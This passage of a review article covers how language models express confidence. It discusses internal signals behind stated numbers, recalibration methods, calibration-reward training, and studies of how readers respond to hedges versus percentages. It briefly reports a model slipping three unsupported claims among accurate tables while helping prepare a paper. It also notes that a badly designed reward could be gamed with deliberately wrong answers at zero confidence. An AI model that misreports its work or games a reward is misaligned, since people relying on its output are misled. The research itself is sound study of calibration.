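If $m$ is 3, the new range is six times as wide as the old one. After this correction, the ranges contained the true value close to 95% of the time in most cases. The method requires past questions with known answers, and it works only if the new questions resemble them. It improves the calibration of the ranges but doesn't make the estimates more accurate.

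### Long answers

A single number is hard to interpret when an answer contains several claims. Suppose a model makes five claims, each with a 90% chance of being true. On average, 90% of the claims will be true. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are true is only 0.9⁵, or 59%. If the errors are related, that chance could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. A stated confidence of "90%" for the whole answer could refer to the expected share of true claims or the chance that all of them are true, so the prompt has to specify which.

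Even a well-defined confidence number for a whole answer cannot show which statement in it is wrong. Sánchez reports that Fable 5, while helping to prepare the paper, presented accurate tables of results alongside three unsupported claims about how the study worked, with no obvious difference in tone. Sánchez found the errors by checking the source documents. This is a single incident, and nobody had asked the model for a number, but it shows how accurate figures can make the false claims around them look reliable.

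A hedge can mark a single claim as doubtful. Numbers can do the same if the prompt asks for a separate probability for each claim. The developer can then check each probability against its claim, instead of deciding whether a mostly correct answer counts as right.

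## Where does the stated number come from, and can training improve it?

When a model states "90%", it could be reporting an estimate of whether its answer is right or imitating how people write about confidence. Xiong and colleagues suspected imitation because so many of the stated numbers were multiples of five. Experiments on open-weight models suggest that models do both to some extent. They seem to form an estimate before being asked, but the number they write is usually too high and leaves out much of the information in their internal state about which answers are right. A developer can correct the overconfidence with a few hundred labelled answers. Getting numbers that better separate right answers from wrong ones requires an extra signal or training, and training helps less on unfamiliar kinds of question.

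### When the confidence forms

A language model processes text in layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can copy, erase or shift these activations and see whether the stated confidence changes.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examines mainly Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. Each prompt contained a question, the model's own short answer, and then a request to choose one of ten confidence classes. The activations at the line break just after the answer already carried a confidence rating. They could not reflect the request that followed, because a token can draw only on the text before it. When the researchers took these activations from a low-confidence answer and inserted them after a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same.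 The opposite swap raised it. Inserting activations one token later had no such effect.

The researchers then used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, and blocked the final position from reading certain parts of the text. Blocking the line break changed up to 21% of the ratings, while blocking the whole question and answer changed about 10%, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. The model therefore seems to retrieve a rating it has already formed, but the effect is modest, so other routes may also contribute.

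Six measures based on token probability accounted for 10% of the variation in that rating, while the activations at the line break accounted for 38%. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates its answer instead of just repeating how probable its words were. However, stated confidence was no better than the answer's average token probability at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

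Timing may explain why a number given after an answer can rank answers better than a hedge written before it. In "I think it was 1903", the hedge comes before the answer, when the rating at the line break does not yet exist. Changing the activations just before the answer had no effect on stated confidence, but the study didn't test hedges.

### A separate signal for being right

Probes of a model's internal state can often predict correctness better than its stated number can. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites probes with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was near chance.

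In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for the reason in three families of 7-to-8-billion-parameter models. They had each model answer every question 50 times and trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers from activations recorded before the model began to answer. For Qwen2.5 7B, the predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem.

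Each probe finds a direction in the model's activations along which accuracy or stated confidence increases. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Between the accuracy and confidence directions, it stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs but doesn't use it when writing the number.

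The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. Activity along two such directions can still rise and fall together. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions and found them about as far apart as random sets. That makes a shared direction less likely, but it doesn't show that stated confidence and accuracy are unrelated.

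They also report that asking for a rating and a solution in one reply made the two directions point in partly opposite ways, with a similarity as low as -0.63, which they call "reasoning contamination". But the prompt asked for the rating first, and they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had done any visible reasoning. The wording of the prompt must have caused the change in some other way.

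### What pushes the number up

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced high ratings to particular parts of two models with 3 billion parameters. Each model answered a question and then rated its answer from 0 to 99. The researchers took wrong answers, replaced each with the correct one as if the model had given it, and kept the cases where this sharply *lowered* the model's confidence. Most of the components responsible were in the middle and late layers, and largely the same ones appeared across three datasets. Cutting the most important connections removed 74% to 79% of the model's preference for high numbers over low ones.

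A control experiment suggests that these components respond to whether an answer is the model's own, regardless of whether it is true. The researchers replaced the model's answers with four kinds of alternative. In one example, where the model had wrongly called the politician Henry Feilden an architect, the replacements were the right answer ("politician"), a synonym ("political leader"), a plausible wrong answer ("priest") and an unrelated phrase ("board game"). On average, all four kinds lowered the preference for high numbers by similar amounts.

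This appears to conflict with the work of Seo and colleagues, who developed a training method called ADVICE. According to *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, they attribute overconfidence partly to ratings that don't take the answer into account. Both could be right if a model gives a high number to anything it would say itself and a lower one to text that someone else has inserted. Xia and colleagues' finding, described earlier, fits this explanation because the answers they compared all came from the model being tested. Zhao and colleagues also looked only at cases where the replacement lowered confidence, which makes the number look more sensitive to the answer than it usually is.

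Training a model to be an assistant probably adds to the bias. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found instruction-tuned models significantly worse calibrated than their base versions under all three ways of asking for confidence. The numeric format may add more bias. In the short-story test from *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, the model wrongly expressed certainty about open questions in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could decline, and 80% when it gave a score from 1 to 5. It tended to answer 5 regardless of the story, but the test used only one model and a very short scale.

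### Does confidence affect what a model does?

Stated confidence should not predict which questions a model declines if it is only a habit of style. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model on 1,000 hard questions with four options each. They first recorded the recalibrated token probability of the chosen option and, in a separate call, the model's rating of its answer in words. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option for declining.

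The worded confidence rating and token probability each helped predict which questions the models declined, even after accounting for the other. This held for the worded rating in all four models, although it separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probability did. Stated confidence therefore reflects something related to the model's choices that isn't simply its chance of being right. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything.

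The researchers also shifted Gemma's activations towards high or low confidence, which moved the share of questions it declined from 66.5% to 7.0%. They present this as causal evidence, but it is partly circular because they built the shift by comparing cases where the model strongly preferred answering over declining with cases where that preference was weak. Strengthening that preference would make the model decline less. They also derived the shift from token probabilities, so the result doesn't show that the stated rating has an effect of its own.

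In a final test, the prompt told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a given threshold. GPT-4o was far more cautious than instructed. According to the researchers' fitted curve, when its recalibrated token probability was 80%, it declined half the time at a threshold of only 46%. A developer who needs a definite cut-off would do better to ask the model for its numeric confidence and apply the cut-off in software.

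### Recalibrating the level

Recalibration requires no access to the model's internals. Suppose a developer checks 200 of the model's answers against a key, and the model has used only three confidence values.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Recalibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 120 | 84 | 70% |
| 80% | 60 | 27 | 45% |
| 50% | 20 | 4 | 20% |

The last column gives the accuracy observed at each stated value. The simplest correction, called histogram binning, replaces the stated value with that accuracy. The samples here are small, so the 70% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, and the 20% about 18.

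Platt scaling fits a smooth curve instead. If $c$ is the stated confidence and $c'$ the corrected one, then

$$\ln\frac{c'}{1-c'}=w\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}+b$$

The curve has only two parameters to estimate, $w$ and $b$, so it needs fewer labelled answers. The curve through the first two rows of the table has $w\approx0.67$ and $b\approx-1.13$. It also covers stated confidences that don't appear in the labelled set. For example, it maps a stated 90% to about 59%.

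Temperature scaling fixes $b$ at zero, so it leaves a stated confidence of 50% unchanged and can never move one of 95% below 50%. This makes it a poor choice when most answers are wrong. Zhao and colleagues' comparison is consistent with this. They fitted each method on half of the answers and measured ECE on the other half. The last column gives the best result from shifting the model's activations away from overconfidence, which they measured on all the answers.

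| Model and dataset | Uncorrected | Temperature | Platt | Histogram binning | Shifted activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.147 | 0.020 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, NQ-Open | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.033 | 0.103 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, NQ-Open | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.036 | 0.191 | 0.088 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.232 | 0.074 |

Platt scaling did better than shifting the activations in every row. Histogram binning made the MMLU result worse, which is strange because about 7,000 labelled answers should be enough to estimate each bin's accuracy. The implementation seems more likely to be at fault than the method.

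Shifting the activations can also lower ECE while making the stated confidence less informative. For Llama on PopQA, a moderate shift gave an ECE of 0.063 and a Brier score of 0.146. A stronger shift lowered ECE to 0.020 but raised the Brier score to 0.161. The answers were the same, so the stronger shift almost certainly made the stated numbers worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

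Recalibration can't separate answers that share a stated value, such as the 84 right and 36 wrong answers at 95% in the earlier example. To tell them apart, the developer needs a signal that differs between them, such as sampling agreement or token probability. Miao and Ungar use a signal from inside the model. Their probe estimates the model's chance of answering each question correctly, and they shift the activations until the stated number matches that estimate. On maths problems, this lowered ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. The method requires access to the model's internals and, as tested, averages 50 ratings per question. Software could also use the probe's estimate directly, without making the model state it.

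Hedges can be recalibrated too. Yeh and colleagues estimate the probability a reader would infer from a sentence, correct it with Platt scaling, look up phrases that express the corrected value, and have a language model rewrite the sentence. If "I'm fairly sure it was 1903" conveys 85% confidence but such answers are right 60% of the time, the new version might begin with "It was probably". They report that this method reduces calibration error by up to 58% on questions like those used for fitting.

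### Rewarding accurate probabilities

Training can change the confidence number a model states. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many replies, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward for reasoning models is one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. Stated confidence does not affect the score, so this reward does not keep it accurate.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error of the stated confidence from that point. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model states $q$, the average reward is

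$$p-\left[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\right]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when $q=p$, so stating the true probability gives the highest average reward. A model with a 70% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.49 if it states 70% and about 0.43 if it states 95%. When the model states its true probability, the average reward is $p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

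The reward must include the point for a right answer, because with the squared error alone, a model could earn a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, has this problem even with the extra point. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated at 50% confidence, would earn $0.5-0.69=-0.19$ on average, while a deliberately wrong one at 0% would earn zero. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works for scoring rules whose penalties stay within a suitable limit, as the Brier score's do.

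They trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and also tested it on six other datasets.

| Source of confidence | HotpotQA: accuracy / AUROC / ECE | Other datasets: accuracy / AUROC / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number before training | 39.7% / 0.54 / 0.53 | 53.3% / 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Stated number, reward for accuracy only | 63.0% / 0.50 / 0.37 | 53.9% / 0.50 / 0.46 |
| Token probability, reward for accuracy only | 63.0% / 0.72 / 0.36 | 53.9% / 0.60 / 0.42 |
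| Separate classifier, reward for accuracy only | 63.0% / 0.66 / 0.07 | 53.9% / 0.58 / 0.24 |
| Stated number, RLCR | 62.1% / 0.69 / 0.03 | 56.2% / 0.68 / 0.21 |

RLCR made the model's stated confidence, previously useless, moderately informative with almost no loss of accuracy. Asking the model to analyse its uncertainty mattered much less than the reward. When the model trained only for accuracy received that instruction, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model reached 0.09 without the analysis.

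The fall in ECE overstates the gain, though. A model that got 62.1% of the questions right and always stated 62.1% would have a Brier score of 0.235. The accuracy-only model scored 0.37 and the RLCR model 0.21, so learning only its overall accuracy could account for more than four fifths of the improvement. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) makes the same point about a 7-billion-parameter agent trained with similar rewards. The agent's average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, closer to its true success rate of 0.057 per step, but AUROC in the first steps of a task rose by only 0.05 to 0.10.

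The training questions may also have made doubtful answers unusually easy to recognise. Damani and colleagues had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of them, so the model could often notice that evidence was missing. In a second experiment, on maths, RLCR had an AUROC of 0.67, well below a separate classifier's 0.78.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) used the same reward in another form and examined the activations behind the stated number. The results suggest that the model already had a signal of how likely it was to succeed, and that training changed a late step that turns this signal into a number. That would explain how training can improve the stated number without teaching the model new facts.

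### Numbers that stay bunched together

A correct reward doesn't guarantee that a model will learn from it. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* describes training Qwen3 14B with an RLCR-style reward, in runs that were only lightly tuned. After 437 steps, the average stated confidence was still about 0.92, while accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.81 across different stretches of training.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model tries. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of replies stated a confidence below 50% before training, even though many answers were wrong. If a model states 95% in 99 of 100 replies, training has almost no chance to reinforce an answer of 40%, even when that would have earned a higher reward. They prove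 that as the share of replies using other values falls, the push away from the dominant value shrinks in proportion.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of training on examples before reinforcement learning. The researchers sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the success rate on that question and the answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the right answers get a target of 0.80 and the wrong ones 0.30, so the average target still equals the success rate of 0.60. They then choose equal numbers of examples for every target value, so the training covers the whole scale. The model learns confidence from all the examples but reasoning only from those with right answers.

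The table gives their results for Qwen3 8B, which they trained on maths problems.

| Training | Maths: AUROC / ECE | Other topics: AUROC / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 / 0.344 | 0.657 / 0.469 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.799 / 0.142 | 0.612 / 0.255 |
| RLCR alone | 0.824 / 0.145 | 0.694 / 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.863 / 0.086 | 0.713 / 0.182 |

On other topics, CalibSFT alone almost halved ECE but worsened the ranking. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains models to state confidence both before and after reasoning, also warns that improving one of these measures can worsen the other.

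Wang and colleagues' evidence on whether RLCR itself improves ranking is inconsistent. AUROC fails to rise in one training run they show, but in the results above RLCR raised it by 0.105 on maths and 0.037 elsewhere, possibly because the two used different questions. Of the five reinforcement learning methods they tested, only C3RL lowered AUROC on maths, and all five did better after CalibSFT. Even the best combination in the table had about twice the ECE on other topics as on maths, so a developer would still need to check a trained model on their own questions.

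### Training models to hedge

Training can also target confidence expressed in words. Wang and colleagues repeated their combined CalibSFT and RLCR training with different ways of expressing confidence, including a choice between "low", "medium" and "high".

| Form | Maths: AUROC / ECE | Other topics: AUROC / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Low, medium or high | 0.796 / 0.159 | 0.677 / 0.203 |
| Whole number from 0 to 9 | 0.841 / 0.141 | 0.694 / 0.167 |
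| Probability in steps of 0.05 | 0.861 / 0.121 | 0.712 / 0.193 |
| Probability in steps of 0.01 | 0.863 / 0.086 | 0.713 / 0.182 |

Numbers ranked answers better than the three words did, partly because more levels produce fewer ties. Going from 21 levels to 101 barely improved the ranking. With RLCR alone, on other topics, the words had a lower ECE than probabilities (0.241 against 0.328) but also a lower AUROC (0.642 against 0.687). Tao and colleagues found the same pattern when comparing requested hedging with numbers in untrained models. The three words were used as ratings, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model could learn to hedge in ordinary sentences.

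Tao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to hedge within its answers, using examples from their own dataset. They report better calibration and discrimination on several sets of questions.

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* introduces Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which needs no answer key because it trains a model to choose hedges that match the uncertainty in its own sampled answers. The training made the hedges match that uncertainty much more closely, with no loss of accuracy, and it also worked with numbers in place of hedges. This training may be harder with some models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that a preregistered attempt to teach Gemma 3 4B to state its sampling agreement as a number failed, and that only a later, unplanned version succeeded.

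Doing without an answer key makes such training cheap, but the model will also learn to state its consistent mistakes without a hedge.

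## Do people judge answers better with numbers or with words?

There is little evidence that people judge a language model's answers more accurately with percentages than with well-chosen words. Hedges that match the model's confidence help readers, but the main experiment on this didn't show participants any percentages. A large experiment that compared percentages with words measured trust and impressions instead of calibration. Research on human forecasters supports numbers more strongly, but part of that support applies only when the numbers make finer distinctions than models usually do.

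### What readers infer from an ordinary answer

A well-calibrated statement helps only if it makes the reader's own confidence more accurate. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured calibration and discrimination for three models and for 301 people who read their answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers took the models' confidence from token probabilities. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

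In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. In the second, 179 people read versions in three lengths, each beginning with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The researchers assigned these phrases without regard to the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of honest wording, they kept only the ratings where the phrase matched the model's confidence.

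| Model | ECE: model / readers, default / readers, matched wording | AUROC: model / readers, default / readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 / 0.264 / 0.150 | 0.751 / 0.589 / 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 / 0.291 / 0.225 | 0.746 / 0.602 / 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 / 0.165 / 0.111 | 0.781 / 0.593 / 0.689 |

With the default explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they were clearly overconfident on the exam questions. Wording matched to the model's confidence closed 35% to 65% of the AUROC gap between readers and the model. It also closed about half of the ECE gap for PaLM 2, 70% for GPT-3.5 and all of it for GPT-4o mini.

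These gains are probably somewhat too large, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best scores on the same ratings. Across all the cut-offs they tried, GPT-3.5's readers averaged an AUROC of 0.649 and an ECE of 0.203, which is a little over half the improvement in the table. That average includes cut-offs nobody would sensibly use, so the real effect is likely between the two. The explanations also differed in more than the confidence phrase. The prompt for low confidence asked the model to explain why it was unsure, and one resulting explanation ended by naming a different option as correct.

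Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and the uncertainty phrase. Across the three models, readers' average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the phrase alone. Both scores are low because the phrases did not yet match the model's confidence. A developer who adds hedges but lets the explanations get longer could lose some of the benefit.

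A percentage might have helped readers judge answers better than the three phrases did. A reader who copied GPT-3.5's token probability would have had an AUROC of 0.751, compared with 0.694 for matched wording. But Steyvers and colleagues didn't test whether people would copy a percentage, and the number a model states on request is often less informative than its token probability.

Matched wording helped people judge the model's answers, but it did not make them more accurate when they answered exam questions themselves. This was because most of them knew too little about the subjects to improve on an answer they had reason to doubt. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

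### Hedges that make people check

Hedges can improve decisions when people can check other sources. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Most participants also saw answers, with links, from a fictional search assistant. The researchers adapted these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and chose the questions so that four answers were right and four wrong.

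One group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", on half of the answers. Another saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A third saw no hedges, and a fourth had no assistant. Hedges appeared on answers at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones.

Even so, the first-person hedges raised participants' accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8% and lowered their agreement with the assistant from 80.9% to 74.8%. The impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. People without the assistant were the most accurate, at 74.2%. The next table separates the questions by whether the assistant was right.

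| What participants saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Assistant that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |

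The hedges seem to have worked by making people check the answers. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet themselves for about 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

Randomly placed hedges could help here because the assistant was wrong half the time, so extra caution usually paid off. Suppose a hedge raises accuracy by $g$ points when the assistant is wrong and lowers it by $\ell$ points when the assistant is right. If the assistant is right a share $a$ of the time, the average effect of hedging is

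$$(1-a)\,g-a\,\ell$$

For the first-person hedges, $g$ is 8.4 and $\ell$ is 3.0, so a random hedge would help only if the assistant was right less than about 74% of the time. For the impersonal hedges, the threshold is 57%. If the assistant were right 95% of the time and the effects stayed the same, a random first-person hedge would cause a net loss of 2.4 points. These figures are rough and come from an exploratory analysis, and people might respond differently to a more accurate assistant. Still, the more accurate an assistant is, the more the value of its hedges depends on discrimination.

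First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the assistant. Their average willingness was 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for the version without hedges. A company that chose its wording by how much users liked the product might remove the hedges that helped users most.

Trust is also a poor measure because people may trust mildly hedged advice whether it is good or bad. Xu, Song and Lee (2025) had 156 people play Codenames, a word-guessing game, with a model's help. Medium verbal uncertainty led to higher trust, satisfaction and performance than high or low verbal uncertainty, regardless of how accurate the advice was.

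Small differences in wording can also change people's reliance on an answer more than most developers would expect. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues described earlier, 52% of people relied on answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% on "I'm fairly sure it's" and 84% on "I'm pretty confident it's". The experiment had 25 participants, so the difference between the first and last phrases is eight people, and the exact figures are uncertain.

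### Percentages and words in the same experiment

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, compared percentages with words directly. They showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot giving one right or wrong answer to a question about a houseplant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some people saw a label for high or low confidence under the answer, some saw the same information in a more prominent bubble, and some saw "85%" or "30%". Others saw an answer that itself expressed confidence in words, with source icons underneath. The rest saw only source icons or nothing extra.

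Participants rated high-confidence answers as only slightly more accurate than low-confidence ones, at 3.77 versus 3.62 out of 5. The format had no significant effect on these ratings or on the difference between high and low confidence, so there was no sign that people responded more strongly to 85% and 30% than to a pair of labels.

Percentages received the lowest initial trust, significantly below the plain labels and the source icons, though the differences were small. The lower trust may have been appropriate, because many of the answers were wrong. It could also reflect the particular values used, since "high confidence" may suggest more than 85% and a bare "30%" may sound worse than "low confidence". The differences in trust disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right.

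The experiment can't show which format makes readers better calibrated, because the displayed confidence was unrelated to whether the answer was right and nobody saw enough answers to learn whether it was reliable. A better test would show people many answers from one model, with either its recalibrated percentages or hedges based on those percentages, and compute the readers' ECE and AUROC.

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people, most of whom preferred percentages because they seemed more exact. But they disagreed about what a percentage measured. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right or the share that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. An exact percentage can therefore leave readers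 unsure what it measures, so "85% likely to be correct" is a safer label than "85% confidence".

More detail about uncertainty isn't always better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several levels of detail and found that marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often, without making them better at detecting its errors. With a structured display that showed uncertainty for relations, people clicked links or searched the web less often. The researchers suggest that people may consult the display instead of checking independently.

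### What human forecasters can teach

Psychology studies have repeatedly found that people tend to prefer words when they express uncertainty and numbers when they receive it. Erev and Cohen (1990), in *Verbal versus numerical probabilities*, call this the preference paradox. The interviewees who preferred percentages were recipients, so their answers fit the pattern. However, *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?* (2019) describes the evidence as unclear and proposes that preferences depend on the kind of uncertainty. It predicts that people will use words more often for gaps in their own knowledge, which is also the usual kind of doubt about a model's factual answer.

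When people can define their own words, they judge about as well in words as in numbers. In *Comparing the Calibration and Coherence of Numerical and Verbal Probability Judgments*, Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick (1993) had each participant choose a small vocabulary of phrases and assign values to them. The probability scores and their components were virtually identical for the two forms. People were more overconfident with words and used the middle of the scale more often with numbers.

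That result concerns what the speaker knows, because each phrase had the value its own speaker gave it. A listener who didn't know those values would have to guess them, and people disagree widely about what they are. So the equal scores don't show that a listener would learn as much from the words as from the numbers.

People can make similar decisions from numbers and from words. *Preference and Belief* (1991) describes an experiment in which Budescu, Weinberg and Wallsten asked people to put a cash value on gambles. People gave roughly the same values whether they saw the chances as numbers, phrases or shaded parts of a circle.

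In one test, people were more consistent with words than with numbers. González-Vallejo and Wallsten (1992), in *Effects of probability mode on preference reversal*, gave 60 people estimates from six analysts and asked them both to choose between lotteries and to bid for them. People often choose one lottery but bid more for the other, and they showed this inconsistency significantly less often when the estimates were in words.

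The best evidence for numbers comes from a forecasting tournament. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts of world events to the levels that common verbal expressions can distinguish. The rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, including when the researchers used the expressions then recommended to intelligence analysts.

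Rounding does the most harm when it changes a forecast by a lot, because the expected Brier penalty is the square of the error. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives an event a 2% chance but has to say "unlikely", which counts as 20%. The expected penalty is 0.18², or about 0.032. If the true chance were 25%, the penalty would be 0.0025. This fits a remark by Jeffrey Friedman, quoted by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events.

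The findings about listeners should apply fairly well to language models, because the listeners are still people, but the findings about speakers are less certain to apply. Wallsten and colleagues' participants chose and scaled their own phrases, whereas a model's accuracy when it says "fairly certain" changes with the difficulty of the questions. People were more overconfident when they used words, but Tao and colleagues usually found a higher calibration error when models gave numbers than when they were asked to hedge. The preference paradox also cannot explain why models hedge in words, since a model's default style comes from its training and its developer's choices.

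Whether the tournament result applies to language models depends on how informative their finer distinctions are. Skilled forecasters may have good reasons to say 2% instead of 10%, but many models give only a handful of round numbers, and rounding those further may lose very little information.

### Is the precision false?

The usual objection to numbers is that "73%" looks like a measurement, whereas a hedge such as "probably" is openly vague. A reader may assume that someone counted something, when the model produced the number the same way it produces any other text. The interviewees who thought percentages were more exact could easily make this mistake.

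Friedman and colleagues' method can test the objection. If the detail in a set of numbers is arbitrary, rounding them should not reduce accuracy. Rounding their forecasters' numbers did make them less accurate, so the detail was not arbitrary. Barbara Mellers, a co-author, accepted in an email to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that false precision can be a real concern. But she argued that in geopolitical forecasting, phrases and overly coarse scales reduce accuracy and discard the most information from the best forecasters.

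A developer can run the same test on a model by rounding its stated numbers and checking whether the Brier score or AUROC gets worse on questions with known answers. In training experiments by Wang, Luo and colleagues, models that used steps of 0.01 ranked answers barely better than those that used steps of 0.05. The experiments compared separately trained models instead of rounding one model's numbers, but the result suggests that changing "73%" to "about 75%" would make little difference to how well the numbers rank answers.

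Rounding doesn't help if the number is too high. If answers marked "about 95%" are right only 70% of the time, the number is misleading, and it may mislead readers more than a vague phrase would. But the error is easy to find, because anyone can collect the answers marked 95% and count how many were right. To check "I'm fairly sure" the same way, a developer would first have to decide what accuracy the phrase implies. Numbers are also easier to compare across answers and to use in calculations, such as whether a second opinion is worth getting.

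### A word followed by a number

One compromise is to give both, as in "It was probably 1903 (about a 70% chance)". For foreign policy, Friedman and colleagues similarly recommend adding numerical estimates to descriptions in ordinary language.

People interpret forecasts more as intended when they see both words and numbers than when they see words alone. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues found that readers' interpretations agreed better with the US intelligence community's official meanings when the number appeared beside the phrase in the text. Similar results exist for NATO's scale, on which "likely" means 60–90% and "unlikely" means 10–40%. Readers saw the scale and then a fictional intelligence forecast. About 40% of them gave a best estimate inside the official range when the forecast contained only the word, compared with 69% when it also contained the range.

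However, the range without the word also produced 69% agreement, so the agreement seems to come mostly from the number. The word alone did very badly. The median estimate was close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely", even though readers had just seen what the terms meant. About one in nine readers answered 50% with no range around it, as if the word suggested no particular probability to them.

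Adding a word to a number can make readers' judgments less accurate if the word's everyday meaning conflicts with the number. Knapp, Gardner and Woolf (2016) tested descriptions of the side effects of a cancer treatment. Readers overestimated the risks much more when they saw a term such as "common" alongside "up to 1 in 10" than when they saw only the number.

The same conflict could arise with language models, because a model's worded and numeric ratings can disagree, as they did in Ghosh and colleagues' tests. A model that chooses both freely might write "almost certainly (60%)". Software can prevent this by recalibrating the number first and then choosing the word from a fixed table. Warren and colleagues tested labels and percentages only separately, so we don't yet know whether combining them makes people better at judging a chatbot's answers.
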